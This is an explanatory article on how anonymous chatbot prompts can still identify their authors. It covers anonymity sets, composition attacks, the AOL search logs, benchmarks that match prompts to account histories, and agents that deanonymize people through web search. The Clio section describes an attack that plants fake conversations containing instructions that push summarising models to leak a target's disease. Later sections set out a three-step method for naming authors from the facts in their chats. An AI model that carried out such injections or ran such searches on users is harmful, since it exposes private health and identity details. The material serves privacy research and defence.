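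A search query is often just a few words, while a conversation can go on for many turns, and users may paste in a contract, a medical letter or a program. Many conversations are short, though. Pham and colleagues counted only what users wrote. In WildChat, where people got free access to OpenAI's models and let researchers keep the conversations, the median conversation had 45 words from the user over about four turns. Conversations with coding agents had a median of 58 words and about eight turns, and the blog posts in an older study of authorship had a median of 335 words. A typical conversation therefore gives the provider less prose to analyse than a blog post does, so much of the risk comes from what the user mentions or pastes.

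A conversation about code can identify its author through details such as file paths, which often include the login name of the computer's owner. Users who paste an error message may not notice that their name is in it. Before testing whether coding conversations could identify their authors, Pham and colleagues had to remove file paths, web addresses, repository names and usernames on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code.

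Conversations also differ from searches in how the provider links them, because the user's software normally sends the earlier turns again with each new one:

| Request | What it contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | A question about leaking bellows |
| 2 | The first question, its answer, and a question about glue |
| 3 | Everything in request 2, the answer about glue, and a repair quote with a postal address |

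Even if U3 sends these requests through three different proxies, the provider can see that the third request contains the other two. The address in the repair quote therefore identifies the author of the whole conversation, including the parts U3 wrote before deciding to paste the quote.

This also removes a protection that ordinary users had in the older schemes. The neighbourhood attack needs rare queries, so it couldn't identify someone from a common question, such as one about the weather. But if four turns of a chat about the weather go through four randomly chosen proxies, the provider can link them just as easily as questions about a harmonium.

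Stokes and Farràs suggest that if linked queries contain quasi-identifiers, a user should belong to many spaces, so that the other users in each space see only a small part of that user's queries. This works for separate searches, but in a chat, whoever forwards the tenth turn can also read the previous nine. Sending the whole conversation through one proxy keeps the other proxies from reading it, but that one proxy sees everything.

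### When the whole group shares the secret

Even if the provider can't narrow the list below k people, it may learn something private about them. Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues give an example in *ℓ-Diversity*. Alice sees an ambulance take her neighbour Bob to hospital and looks at the hospital's published records, which are 4-anonymous. She knows his ZIP code and that he is a 31-year-old American. Four records fit him, and all four patients have cancer, so she learns that Bob has cancer even though she can't tell which record is his.

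This homogeneity problem can arise by chance. Suppose a table has 60,000 records in groups of five, and three diagnoses are equally common. All five patients in a group have the same diagnosis with probability 3 × (1/3)⁵ = 1/81. About 148 of the 12,000 groups would then be uniform, exposing the diagnoses of about 740 people.

Suppose U1, U2 and U3 share the same neighbourhood and each sends one long series of questions. If all three series are about living with epilepsy, the provider can't match them to the three users, but it can conclude that all three probably have epilepsy. A relay for members of an epilepsy charity would have the same weakness on a larger scale. With 5,000 members, k might be 5,000, but knowing that someone used the relay would still reveal the sensitive fact.

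Machanavajjhala and colleagues propose ℓ-diversity as a remedy, which requires each group to contain a good mix of sensitive values. A hospital can rearrange its records to achieve this before publishing them, but the designer of a relay or UPIR network doesn't know what users will ask, and collecting their medical histories to find out would undermine the privacy the network is meant to protect.

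### What the observer already knows

A group of records with different secrets can still fail to hide a person's secret if the observer knows something else about that person. Alice's pen-friend Umeko is in the same hospital. She matches four records, two with heart disease and two with a viral infection, so the table alone gives each diagnosis a probability of 1/2. But Umeko is Japanese, and Alice knows heart disease is rare in Japan. If this makes heart disease a tenth as likely for Umeko as for the others in her group, and doesn't change the likelihood of infection, the weights are 2 × 0.1 for heart disease and 2 × 1 for infection. The probability of a viral infection rises to 2/2.2, or about 91%.

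Machanavajjhala and colleagues distinguish knowledge about populations, such as how common a disease is, from knowledge about particular people. Alice might know that Bob doesn't have pneumonia, because he has no symptoms. A provider may have both kinds of knowledge. It could estimate from public statistics how many marine engineers live in a town, and it could know from their own accounts that U2 sold a harmonium last year and that U1 is allergic to dust. If the proxies leave U1, U2 and U3 equally likely to be the sender, such details can make one of them far more likely than the others.

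A table's publisher at least controls the columns, but relay operators don't control what their users write or what the provider already knows about them, so they can't calculate k from their own records.

### Combining anonymous releases

Two datasets can each satisfy k-anonymity and still expose someone who appears in both. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives an example with two hospitals in the same city, one of which publishes records with k = 4 and the other with k = 6. Alice's employer knows that she is 28 and has been a patient at both. Her age and ZIP code match four records in the first table and six in the second. AIDS is the only condition that appears in both groups of records, so her employer can infer that she has it.

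The employer intersects lists of diseases in the same way that a provider intersects lists of possible senders. Ganta and colleagues tested the attack on two sets of US census data. They drew two samples from each set, with 5,000 people in common, and anonymised the samples separately with k = 5. Combining the samples revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of those people in one dataset and about 60% in the other. It narrowed the possible occupations to four or fewer for more than 60% and about 95% of them, respectively.

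The dataset with the higher figures listed 247 occupations, and the other listed 14. With more possible values, two groups are less likely to share a wrong one. Ganta and colleagues found that the variety of values people actually had mattered more than the number listed. Conversations vary far more than census occupations, so combining them should be at least as revealing. Larger groups helped in the experiments, and ℓ-diversity reduced the problem but did not solve it.

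Someone who uses two relays faces a similar risk. Suppose the first has 40 users in U3's region and the second has 30. The provider receives questions about harmoniums from both, and the content shows that one person from the region wrote them all. If U3 is the only person in the region who uses both relays, the anonymity set has one member. Both operators kept their promises, but neither could have calculated the risk without the other's customer list.

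Ganta and colleagues contrast k-anonymity with differential privacy, which adds randomness to the results of an analysis. Changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection. This limit holds whatever the observer already knows. If two analyses of the same data each have ε = 0.5, their combined limit is ε = 1, or a factor of about 2.7. *The Curse of Dimensionality* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025) recommends differential privacy as a predictable method for the same reasons.

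Differential privacy suits statistics about many people, where one person's contribution shouldn't matter much. In a chat, the answer has to depend on what one person asked. If someone asks about epilepsy medication, adding enough noise to the question to hide its subject would also make it hard for the model to give a useful answer.

### Too many details for anyone to match

Two facts were enough to make the marine engineer nearly unique, and most conversations reveal more than two. Aggarwal (2005), in *On k-Anonymity and the Curse of Dimensionality*, calculated what happens as the number of attributes grows, even if the observer knows each one only roughly. Suppose every attribute divides people into two equal halves, independently of the others. Among N people, a combination of d attributes then fits N/2ᵈ on average:

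| Number of attributes | Average matches among 10,000 relay users | Average matches among 300 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 | 293,000 |
| 14 | 0.6 | 18,300 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 286 |
| 25 | Almost none | 9 |
| 30 | Almost none | 0.3 |

Aggarwal calculated the probability that a combination of attributes fitting at least one person in the United States fits at least two, taking the population as 300 million. His formula gives 99.9% for 25 attributes, 13% for 30 and 0.4% for 35. Using the world population, then about six billion, delays the drop by only four or five attributes.

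A conversation may contain clues to dozens of such attributes, including whether the author has children, drives, works nights, rents a home or spells "colour" with a u. Far fewer than half of people share some of these attributes. Pham and colleagues limited their coding experiments to English because so few developers wrote in other languages that the language alone would identify those who did.

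Real attributes overlap, however. People with children are more likely to drive, so learning that a parent drives doesn't halve the list of candidates again. Aggarwal tested artificial data with clusters of similar people. The clustering slowed the loss of anonymity, but with more than 45 attributes almost none of the 10,000 records had a match. In simulated shopping data, the share of customers with a match fell quickly once an observer could use 15 to 20 items.

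The usual response is to make the data coarser, but this loses a lot of information. In the shopping data with 50 to 60 items, even the closest pairs of records were 50–60% as far apart as the two most different records. Making such a pair look identical would erase most of what distinguished shoppers from each other. Coarsening a long conversation would likewise remove details needed for a useful answer. For example, a question about "a person in a town with a health problem" is safe to send but too vague to answer usefully.

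### The AOL search logs

At the end of July 2006, the US internet company AOL published its customers' searches from March to May for anyone who wanted to do research. It replaced each account name with a number but kept the text of the searches. According to the World Privacy Forum's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2006), the files contained 21,011,340 new queries from 657,426 accounts, or about 32 per account. Each entry included the account's number, the query, the time to the second and, if the user clicked on a result, its rank and the website's address.

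AOL user No. 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, several people named Arnold, and homes sold in one subdivision in the same county. The New York Times used these searches to identify the user as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow. When a reporter read some of the searches to her, she said, "Those are my searches." *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (Schneier, 2006) reproduces the newspaper's account.

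None of those three searches would have been enough to identify the user alone. Many people might look for a landscaper in Lilburn, and many more might look up somebody called Arnold, but the account number showed that one person had done both. In UPIR terms, AOL gave its users pseudonymity, and the linked queries contained a quasi-identifier.

Some accounts were easier to identify. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, searched the files for obvious patterns. EFF's *Request for Investigation and Complaint for Injunctive Relief* lists 175 searches by 106 users that appeared to contain Social Security numbers, 8,457 searches by 3,739 users with apparent phone numbers, and 10,835 searches by 4,099 users with apparent street addresses. Each group of users made up less than 1% of the accounts. A filter could have caught many of these entries, but it would probably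 have missed the searches about landscapers and people called Arnold.

AOL apologised and took the files down after about ten days, but by then other sites had copied them. Its spokesman said that the company hadn't provided any personally identifiable data with the records, but that the searches themselves sometimes included it. Prompts can likewise identify their senders even after a relay operator strips names and addresses from them.

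An identified search history can also be misleading. Arnold often looked up her friends' illnesses, so someone who read her searches without knowing this might have concluded that she had several serious diseases. Some of the histories in the logs probably also combined several people's searches, because people may have shared accounts.

### Summaries that need a minimum number of chats

AOL published every query. AI companies that report on how people use their models usually publish summaries instead, which should be much safer. Anthropic's system for this is called Clio, or more recently Anthropic Insights. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, describe four layers of protection:

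1. A language model summarises each conversation and has instructions to leave out personal details.
2. The system groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few conversations or users. The minimum might be 50 conversations, for example.
3. A second model writes a short description of each remaining group.
4. A third model rates how well the description protects privacy, and the system removes descriptions with low ratings.

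The minimum size works like k-anonymity, in that a description covering at least 50 conversations shouldn't reveal what any one of them said. But this assumes that the conversations come from different, real people. Annamalai and colleagues had an attacker add fake conversations that resembled the target's, so that a group could reach the minimum size with only one real conversation in it. Stokes and Farràs had warned that k − 1 members of an anonymity set can expose the remaining one, and in this attack those k − 1 members were fake. The fake conversations also contained instructions that made the models more likely to repeat the target's private information.

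The experiments ran a local copy of the system on 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and 100 invented medical conversations, which served as targets. The attacker knew each target's age, sex and one symptom, and tried to work out which of 47 diseases the target had. From those facts alone, the attacker guessed correctly for 22% of the targets. With the published descriptions, this rose to 39% when the system used Claude models and 81% when it used Qwen, a family of open models.

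Those figures include guesses that the attacker made when the descriptions didn't help. A more cautious attacker answered only when a description named a disease. With Claude models, it answered for 17% of the targets and was always right. With Qwen, it answered for 65% and was right 98% of the time. The modest rise in the average success rate therefore greatly understates the harm to the people affected.

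The rating step didn't help. In a separate test where the attacker knew five symptoms, 163 descriptions revealed a target's disease, but the models used to check them flagged none as a privacy violation and gave more than half the highest possible rating. The explanations they generated were that the descriptions contained no names or places and that ages and symptoms were common information, which overlooked that such details can act as a quasi-identifier.

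Annamalai and colleagues also tried the attack on Urania, a similar system with differential privacy. With ε = 25, between 15% and 51% of the cautious attacker's answers were right, depending on the models. This setting is very weak (e²⁵ is about 72 billion), but the random noise still made the attacker's answers unreliable. With ε = 50, the attacker was right 58% to 100% of the time. Stronger protection makes the summaries less useful, and Urania already missed topics at weak settings.

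The attack becomes harder as the number of conversations grows, because the fake ones are less likely to end up in a group with the target. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the cautious attacker could give an answer for 26% of the targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000, and Clio can analyse millions. The targets were invented, and the attacker knew which models the system used. These results therefore don't show that anyone has extracted a real user's disease from Anthropic's published summaries.

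Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when Annamalai and colleagues reported it, but questioned whether an attacker could meet the conditions in practice. It said it was considering better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it described a pilot programme that let outside researchers study conversations through the system, and it published some of the resulting summaries. Auditors it had hired could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider that researchers, or people they know, might plant conversations before a study. This is a fair objection, because someone who knows what a study will cover can target fake conversations much more precisely than a stranger could.

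## Matching anonymous prompts to known account histories

Many people who switch to a relay have already used the same provider's models under their own names. The provider still has those conversations and can compare them with the prompts the relay forwards. If U3 asked about harmonium bellows from a named account in March and through a relay in June, the provider may recognise U3 even though the relay removed every name and address.

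Pham and colleagues built the first benchmark of this risk, PromptAnonBench, from real conversations with language models. They assume that the relay also hides when users sent their prompts, so the provider can use only the text. The provider can identify the earlier conversations of some of the relay's users (the known users) but has no history for the rest (the unknown users).

### Histories built from public data

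Providers don't publish their customers' chat histories, so the benchmark uses two public collections in their place:

| | WildChat | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 172,509 | 3,989 |
| Users | 25,357 | 146 |
| Average conversations per user | 7 | 27 |
| Content | General chats with OpenAI's models, 2024–25 | Programming with AI agents, 2026 |
| What counts as one user | The same network address, browser details and language setting | The same username on GitHub or, failing that, the same code repository |

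WildChat has no usernames because its free chatbot didn't require an account. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, recorded each visitor's IP address and some technical details that browsers send automatically. They published the addresses only as hashes, which are codes that stay the same for the same address without revealing it. They also warned that researchers might use this information to link a person's conversations, as the benchmark does.

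The other collection, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), contains sessions from developers who had agreed to save them alongside their public code. Both collections omit the names, email addresses and phone numbers that their creators' software detected. A real provider would also have those clues.

Pham and colleagues sorted each collection by time. They used the latest quarter of the conversations as the anonymous prompts and the earlier three quarters as the identified histories, as if everyone had switched to a relay on the same day. They ran the test with six different parts of the history to see whether its age and length affected the results.

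### How the provider compares conversations

The benchmark compares conversations using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The benchmark uses a Google model that produces 3,072 numbers for each conversation.

If each text were represented by only two numbers, U3's anonymous question might become (0.8, 0.6), U3's earlier conversation about bellows (0.6, 0.8), and someone else's conversation about visas (0.96, −0.28). Multiplying the question's numbers by the corresponding numbers for each conversation and adding the results gives a similarity of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 for the bellows conversation and 0.60 for the visa conversation. A similarity of 1 would mean that two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction.

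The benchmark also tests an older method that counts strings of four characters, such as "harm" and "armo", and gives less weight to strings that appear in many conversations. These strings reflect spelling and punctuation as well as subject matter.

With either kind of numbers, the provider can pick a suspect in three ways:

- **Nearest neighbour** picks the person who wrote the single most similar earlier conversation.
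- **Nearest centroid** averages each person's earlier conversations and picks the person with the closest average. It gives less weight to features that vary a lot within one person's conversations.
- **Logistic regression** learns from the histories how strongly each number counts for or against each person, then picks the most probable one.

Each method also produces a confidence score. The provider accepts a match only if the score passes a threshold, and otherwise treats the author as unknown. With a lower threshold, the provider identifies more of the known users but also matches more unknown authors to accounts that aren't theirs.

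### How often the matches were right

The benchmark measures success with two rates. The detection and identification rate is the share of known users for whom the provider correctly attributes at least one anonymous conversation. The false acceptance rate is the share of unknown users for whom it wrongly attributes at least one conversation to a known user. Suppose a relay has 30 known users and 20 unknown ones. If the provider correctly identifies 18 of the known users at least once and mistakes two of the unknown users for known ones at least once, the detection and identification rate is 60% and the false acceptance rate is 10%.

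With the threshold set for a false acceptance rate of 10%, Pham and colleagues report these results:

| | SWE-chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Known users in the test | About 30 | About 500–1,500 |
| Known users correctly identified at least once | About 50–75% | Up to about 10% |
| The same rate for random guessing | At most 5% | At most 1% |

The SWE-chat figures come from matching with embeddings, using an account history that runs right up to the switch. The match rates stayed far above guessing even when software rewrote the prompts before the matching.

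Averages worked well on SWE-chat, where each person had almost four times as many conversations as on WildChat. On WildChat, nearest neighbour and logistic regression did better. Character strings were less effective than embeddings on SWE-chat, but with logistic regression they did about as well on WildChat. Longer conversations were generally easier to attribute with embeddings. In early experiments, asking a language model to choose among the best candidates didn't improve the results.

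Matching worked less well with older histories, but still much better than guessing. One match correctly linked two WildChat conversations written five months apart, from among more than 40,000 candidates. Using a longer span of history didn't always help, because it also included more people who could be confused with the prompt's author.

Other research suggests why an old history stays informative. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, separated what WildChat users asked for from how they phrased it. According to their fitted curves for 2,032 long-term users, someone who has started 20 conversations has made about 14 kinds of request but used only three or four kinds of phrasing. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months and also found that individual habits changed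 little. But they measured broad features, such as sentence length and type of task, which many people share.

### What one correct match is worth

Counting a user as identified after one correct match makes the rates look more alarming than per-conversation rates. If the provider has a 5% chance of correctly attributing each conversation, and the chances are independent, it has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of correctly attributing at least one of a user's 20 conversations. On average, however, 19 of the 20 will remain anonymous. The false acceptance rate also rises with the number of conversations, so the provider must set a stricter threshold. On WildChat, logistic regression attributed noticeably more conversations than the other methods without identifying many more people, so it must have found more conversations by the same users.

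The provider also can't tell which of its matches are correct. Suppose a relay has 1,000 known users and 1,000 unknown ones, and the WildChat rates apply. The provider correctly names 100 known users and gives 100 unknown users somebody else's name, so it is right about at most half the people it names. With 4,000 unknown users, it would be right about at most one in five. These are upper limits because neither rate counts known users whom the provider confuses with each other. If the SWE-chat rate were 60%, the provider could be right about up to six in seven of the people it names when the two groups are the same size.

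Letting the provider name several candidates hardly helped on SWE-chat, because the first name was usually right whenever the provider was confident enough to accept a match. It helped more on WildChat, because the first name was wrong more often. A short list with many errors may help a provider choose advertisements, but it would be poor evidence in a lawsuit.

The SWE-chat rates are also imprecise because they depend on only about 30 people. If the provider identified 18 of them, the true rate could plausibly be from about 42% to 75%. The WildChat rate is more precise because it comes from a much larger group, though it has other problems.

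### Recognising a person or a project

Developers often work on the same project for a long time. If someone spends March and April building an app for beekeepers, their April prompts will resemble their March prompts, whatever their writing style. Removing usernames and file paths doesn't hide the topic. When Pham and colleagues had no username, they treated the repository as the user, so in those cases recognising the project was the same as recognising the author.

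SWE-chat also covers a short period. Baumann and colleagues say the release with roughly 6,000 sessions, the number the benchmark started with, covers about three months. Even the oldest histories were therefore only weeks or months old, and many projects would still have been under way. Just under a fifth of the sessions came from a single repository owned by the company behind the recording tool.

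A developer loses their anonymity whether the provider identifies them through a project or through their style, but the method affects how long the risk lasts. Someone who starts a new project after switching to a relay may be much harder to match than the benchmark suggests.

The same is true of people who use a relay only for sensitive questions. In the benchmark, everyone moves all their conversations at once, so the anonymous conversations cover much the same subjects as the account history. The delivery driver might keep using a named account for routes and recipes, and use the relay only to ask about epilepsy. If the driver has never mentioned epilepsy before, the provider has no earlier conversation on that subject to match.

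WildChat raises a different problem, because the benchmark has to infer who its users are. Pham and colleagues correctly argue that splitting one person's conversations across several identities can only lower the measured success rate, since the benchmark counts a mistake if the provider correctly matches someone's phone to their laptop. But Hicke and Tomlinson point out that an address can also combine several people. Colleagues who share an office network and have the same browser and language setting count as one user, so the benchmark would record a success if the provider matched one colleague's prompt to another's history.

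Automated use may also affect the results. Hicke and Tomlinson found that 39% of the latest version of WildChat consists of prompts built from repeated templates. Most of the most common templates appeared in bursts after September 2024, the period when the same service collected most of the benchmark's data. Pham and colleagues removed conversations with the same opening or ending if several users had sent them. If only one user had sent them, they kept the first two. When one of these fell in the history and the other among the anonymous prompts, the provider would have had an easy match. Real people reuse prompts too, so such matches aren't necessarily artificial, but they are weak evidence about ordinary conversation.

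### Style alone

Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026), in *PromptPrint*, tested style separately from word choice. They took 1,034 WildChat users with 20 English prompts each, using only the first prompt of every conversation. Half of the prompts had 98 characters or fewer. In each of five rounds, the system learned from 16 prompts by each of about 828 users, then tried to name the authors of two further prompts per user:

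| What the system compared | Correct on the first guess |
|---|---|
| Ten measures of style, such as word length and punctuation | 24.9% |
| Embeddings | 52.4% |
| Words and pairs of words | 63.0% |
| Words and embeddings together | 64.2% |

Random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time, so even the ten style measures carry a lot of information. But the figure for words doesn't reflect writing habits alone, because words also reveal the subject. A system could recognise U3 from the word "harmonium" without learning anything about how U3 writes.

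These rates are far higher than the 10% for WildChat in PromptAnonBench, but Patel and colleagues set an easier task. Every author was in the list of candidates, so the system didn't have to reject strangers. The users were also among the most active, and the paper doesn't mention testing on later prompts or removing repeated ones. When the system did have to reject strangers, the version that compared words accepted only 16.6% of the real users' prompts at a false acceptance rate of 1%.

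Patel and colleagues describe a paradox in which writing style distinguishes people across a population but varies too much to identify them from one prompt. The same person may write short commands with many digits when programming and longer sentences when asking about history. Averaging across prompts reduces this variation. Suppose punctuation makes up 6% of Ann's characters and 4% of Bob's on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between prompts. If a provider guesses Ann when the figure is above 5% and Bob otherwise, it will be right about 63% of the time with one prompt and about 91% of the time with the average of 16 prompts.

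This explanation is plausible, but the paper's main evidence for it is unconvincing. Patel, Narayan and Patel rely on d′, which measures how far apart the average scores of real users and strangers are. Style had a d′ of 0.95, higher than words or embeddings. However, d′ doesn't show which group scored higher, and another of their results shows that real users scored higher than strangers only about 28% of the time, so the strangers usually looked like the better match. This probably happened because the test compared each real user with their own profile, but each stranger with whichever of the 828 or so profiles fitted best, and with only ten measures, at least one profile will nearly always fit.

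Zhu and colleagues offer better evidence that people differ in how they phrase requests. The average difference in phrasing was about 0.156 between users and 0.08–0.11 between one user's successive conversations, where 0 means identical. Of 1,911 users, 318 wrote "please" in at least one of their first five conversations. Those users wrote it in 29% of their later conversations, compared with 2.5% for the other users.

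The provider can therefore infer quite a lot from a single "please" about which group the author belongs to, but very little about which member wrote the prompt. If all 1,911 people were equally likely to have written a prompt, seeing the word would raise the probability that the author was one of the 318 from 17% to 70%. Each of those 318 people would still have only a 0.22% chance of being the author.

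### Grouping conversations without a name

A provider with no history for U3 can still try to work out which anonymous conversations have the same author. The simplest method that Pham and colleagues tested links any two conversations whose embeddings are similar enough, then treats all conversations connected by a chain of links as one person's. Another method, Leiden, searches for groups with more links inside them than chance would produce. The provider can set the similarity threshold using conversations whose authors it knows.

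The benchmark scores the resulting clusters with BCubed F. For each conversation, precision is the share of its cluster that has the same author, and recall is the share of that author's conversations that are in the cluster. BCubed F is 2PR/(P + R), where P and R are the average precision and recall over all conversations, so a perfect result scores 1.

Suppose U3 wrote four conversations and U6 wrote two. The provider puts three of U3's and one of U6's in the same cluster, and leaves each of the other two in its own cluster. The average precision is 0.75 and the average recall is 0.58, which gives a score of 0.66.

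The best methods scored about 0.45–0.6 on SWE-chat and 0.4–0.5 on WildChat. Naive methods, such as putting every conversation in one cluster or leaving each on its own, scored about 0.1–0.3. The provider's clusters were therefore usually less accurate than the one in the example, but they still revealed a good deal about who wrote what.

### What this means for networks of proxies

Clustering can supply the linked queries that an intersection attack needs. For this purpose, precision matters more than recall. In the 12-user network, three correctly linked queries were enough on average to identify U3, so the provider could miss most of U3's conversations and still succeed if the ones it linked all came from U3.

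The attack takes more conversations when more of the links are wrong. When one link in ten was wrong, each extra point made a candidate 28 times as likely. If half of the conversations in a cluster came from random users, each of U3's neighbours would submit about 17% of them and every other account about 4%, so each extra point would make a candidate about four times as likely. The provider would then need about 12 conversations on average to make U3 at least 28 times as likely as U10, compared with about two when one link in ten is wrong.

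If the provider can match a conversation directly to U3's account history, it doesn't need an intersection attack or knowledge of who can use which proxy, and a network with k-anonymous neighbourhoods can't prevent the match. One correct match can also lead the provider to attribute a whole cluster to the same user. In the example with six conversations, attributing the largest cluster to U3 would expose three of U3's conversations, but it would also wrongly attribute one of U6's to U3.

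The number of possible senders still matters when the text provides only weak evidence. In another test by Patel and colleagues, the word-based system was right 76.9% of the time with 100 candidates and 62.3% with 1,034. The difference can be much larger. Suppose U3's history makes U3 ten times as likely as anyone else to have written a certain prompt. In the Pappus network, where the proxies leave only U1, U2 and U3 as possible senders, the probability that U3 wrote it rises from 33% to 83%. Among 10,000 equally likely users of a relay, the same evidence raises it from 0.01% to about 0.1%.

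## Identifying people from the facts in their conversations

What people write can identify them even if they have never used a provider's models under their own name and so have left it no account history to match. Anyone who has the text of a conversation can collect the facts in it and search the web for a person who fits. This includes the provider, a relay operator, a ProxyGPT volunteer, a researcher who downloads published chats, and a lawyer who obtains chats in a lawsuit.

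### From a conversation to a name

Suppose somebody uses a relay to ask about harmonium bellows. They mention that they teach chemistry, that the instrument belongs to a village museum, and that it has to be ready for a concert in May. They also ask whether their epilepsy medication could be making their hands shake. A search for the author has three steps:

1. A language model lists the facts that might distinguish the author, such as the job, the museum and the concert.
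2. It searches for public pages that match several of these facts. The museum's newsletter might thank a chemistry teacher for repairing its harmonium.
3. It compares each candidate with the whole conversation. If the teacher in the newsletter retired years ago, they probably aren't the author.

If the match is right, the searcher has also learned that this teacher takes epilepsy medication, which no public page mentions. Reporters identified Thelma Arnold from her AOL searches in much the same way, but they did it by hand. Language models make it practical to try this on thousands of people.

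### Scientists who described their research

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked people, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work. Anthropic had redacted some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to find the research that the scientists described. A language model picked out 24 interviews that discussed published work, and a model with web search looked for the publications. It gave seven matches its highest confidence rating, and Li accepted six of them after comparing them with the interviews by hand. Some of the six involved a thesis, which has only one author, but a match to a paper with several authors only narrows the search to a few people. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

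In the seventh interview, the scientist seemed to describe a paper still under review. The search found earlier papers by a very similar group of authors, so the match may become certain once the new paper is published. An anonymous text can therefore become easier to identify long after its release.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 33 of the same 125 scientists who had talked about their past research. Their system gave names for 11 of them and no name for the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the names correct and found that the other two conflicted with the interviews, which gives a precision (the share of names that were correct) of 82%.

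Both studies succeeded with about a quarter of the interviews they searched, but they had selected the most promising ones, and their successes amount to 5% and 7% of all 125 scientists. The interviews were also unusually revealing, because the interviewer asked each scientist to describe a recent project from first idea to final result, then asked follow-up questions that brought out more details. Scientists publish papers about the same projects, whereas few people who ask a chatbot about recipes or visas have described the same matter in public.

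Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. The first pass gave confident answers for 124, but 60 of those answers pointed to the interview collection itself and three named a business. Wen and Li then repeated the searches and normally accepted a person only if the same name came up in at least three of four runs. This left 43 interviews, or 3.4%. The rate was highest for scientists, and only three of the 125 people in creative jobs were among the 43.

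None of these researchers had a list of the real participants to check their answers against. Repeating a search removes random mistakes, but not consistent ones. For example, if two people worked on the same project, the search might return the better-known one every time. The searches probably missed some identifiable people too, so the true share could be higher or lower than 3.4%.

Li contacted Anthropic a day after the release and suggested taking the interviews down. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have the raw transcripts published and knew not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard." Their agreement doesn't show that they could judge the risk. To avoid sharing identifying information, a scientist would have had to know that an ordinary description of a research method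 could identify them.

### Tests with known answers

To measure accuracy properly, researchers need to test on people whose identities they already know. Lermen and colleagues found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%) and gave wrong names for 25, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

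These users put their real names in their profiles, so they probably write more freely about their employers and home towns than people who want to remain anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be about the same for other users. Even if it is, the names would be less reliable, because the agent would identify fewer people correctly. It gave a wrong name for about 7% of the users in the study. If it did the same for a more careful group but correctly identified only 5% of them, only about 40% of the names it gave would be right.

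Another test went in the opposite direction, from a named person to their posts. The system started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and had to find the matching accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The table shows the share of the 987 people it found when it answered only if it was confident enough to reach a given precision:

| Method | Found at 90% precision | Found at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
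| Comparing listed attributes, such as employers and cities | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Comparing embeddings of profile summaries | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Comparing embeddings, then having language models check the closest accounts | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The first method adapts Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack on the Netflix ratings. In the last method, a language model chose from the 100 most similar accounts and a stronger model checked the choice. This made the biggest difference at 99% precision, where a system has to identify its doubtful matches.

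All 987 people had an account to find, but a real searcher couldn't assume that everyone did. Lermen and colleagues studied this problem with Reddit users, whose comments they split into two periods at least a year apart. They report that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their system would still find at least 9% of the people who had one, at 90% precision.

The test was too small to support that claim. Among a million people, 100 would have a match and the system would find nine of them, so a precision of 90% would allow only one wrong name. But the test included only about 5,000 people without a match. Even if the system made no mistakes with them, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 5,000, which would produce about 600 wrong names alongside the nine right ones.

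Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews about real people so that they would know whom each interview described. They chose people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to pages about their work. A language model wrote the interviews from those pages, with instructions to leave out names and employers. Human judges who tried to tell these interviews from real ones were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

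The five best of the 15 model setups identified 47–48% of the people. For six setups, confidence was also a good sign that an answer was reliable. Wen and Li found that between 89% and 97% of these setups' confident answers were right.

On average across the setups, confident answers correctly identified 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's university, field and publications together point to one person, while many actors share the credits for the same film. When the right name appeared in the search results, the models recognised it in 91% of cases, so most failures happened because the search never found the person.

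Even without web search, three models with publicly available weights used knowledge from their training to identify 15–28% of the people.

These rates would be much lower for people with little public information. Everyone in the test had introduced themselves online, and the test interviews took their facts from public pages, so the text matched the evidence more closely than usual. The 3.4% for real interviews is probably a better guide to what happens when people simply talk about their jobs, although it came from a different model and there was no answer key to check it against.

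### Ordinary chats

Evidence from everyday chatbot use is much more limited. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, started with 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from their own group, which had at most 12 users. A language model selected 30 conversations that seemed relevant to privacy, leaving out those mainly about debugging code or correcting grammar. The researchers masked names, email addresses and file paths, then gave all 30 to an agent with web search.

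The agent correctly named one member of the group. It narrowed the possibilities in stages:

1. Clues to a rough location and an institution left a large group of people.
2. The person's role and research topic pointed to a particular team or field.
3. References to publications left a few candidates.
4. Dated events in the chats matched only one candidate's public career history.

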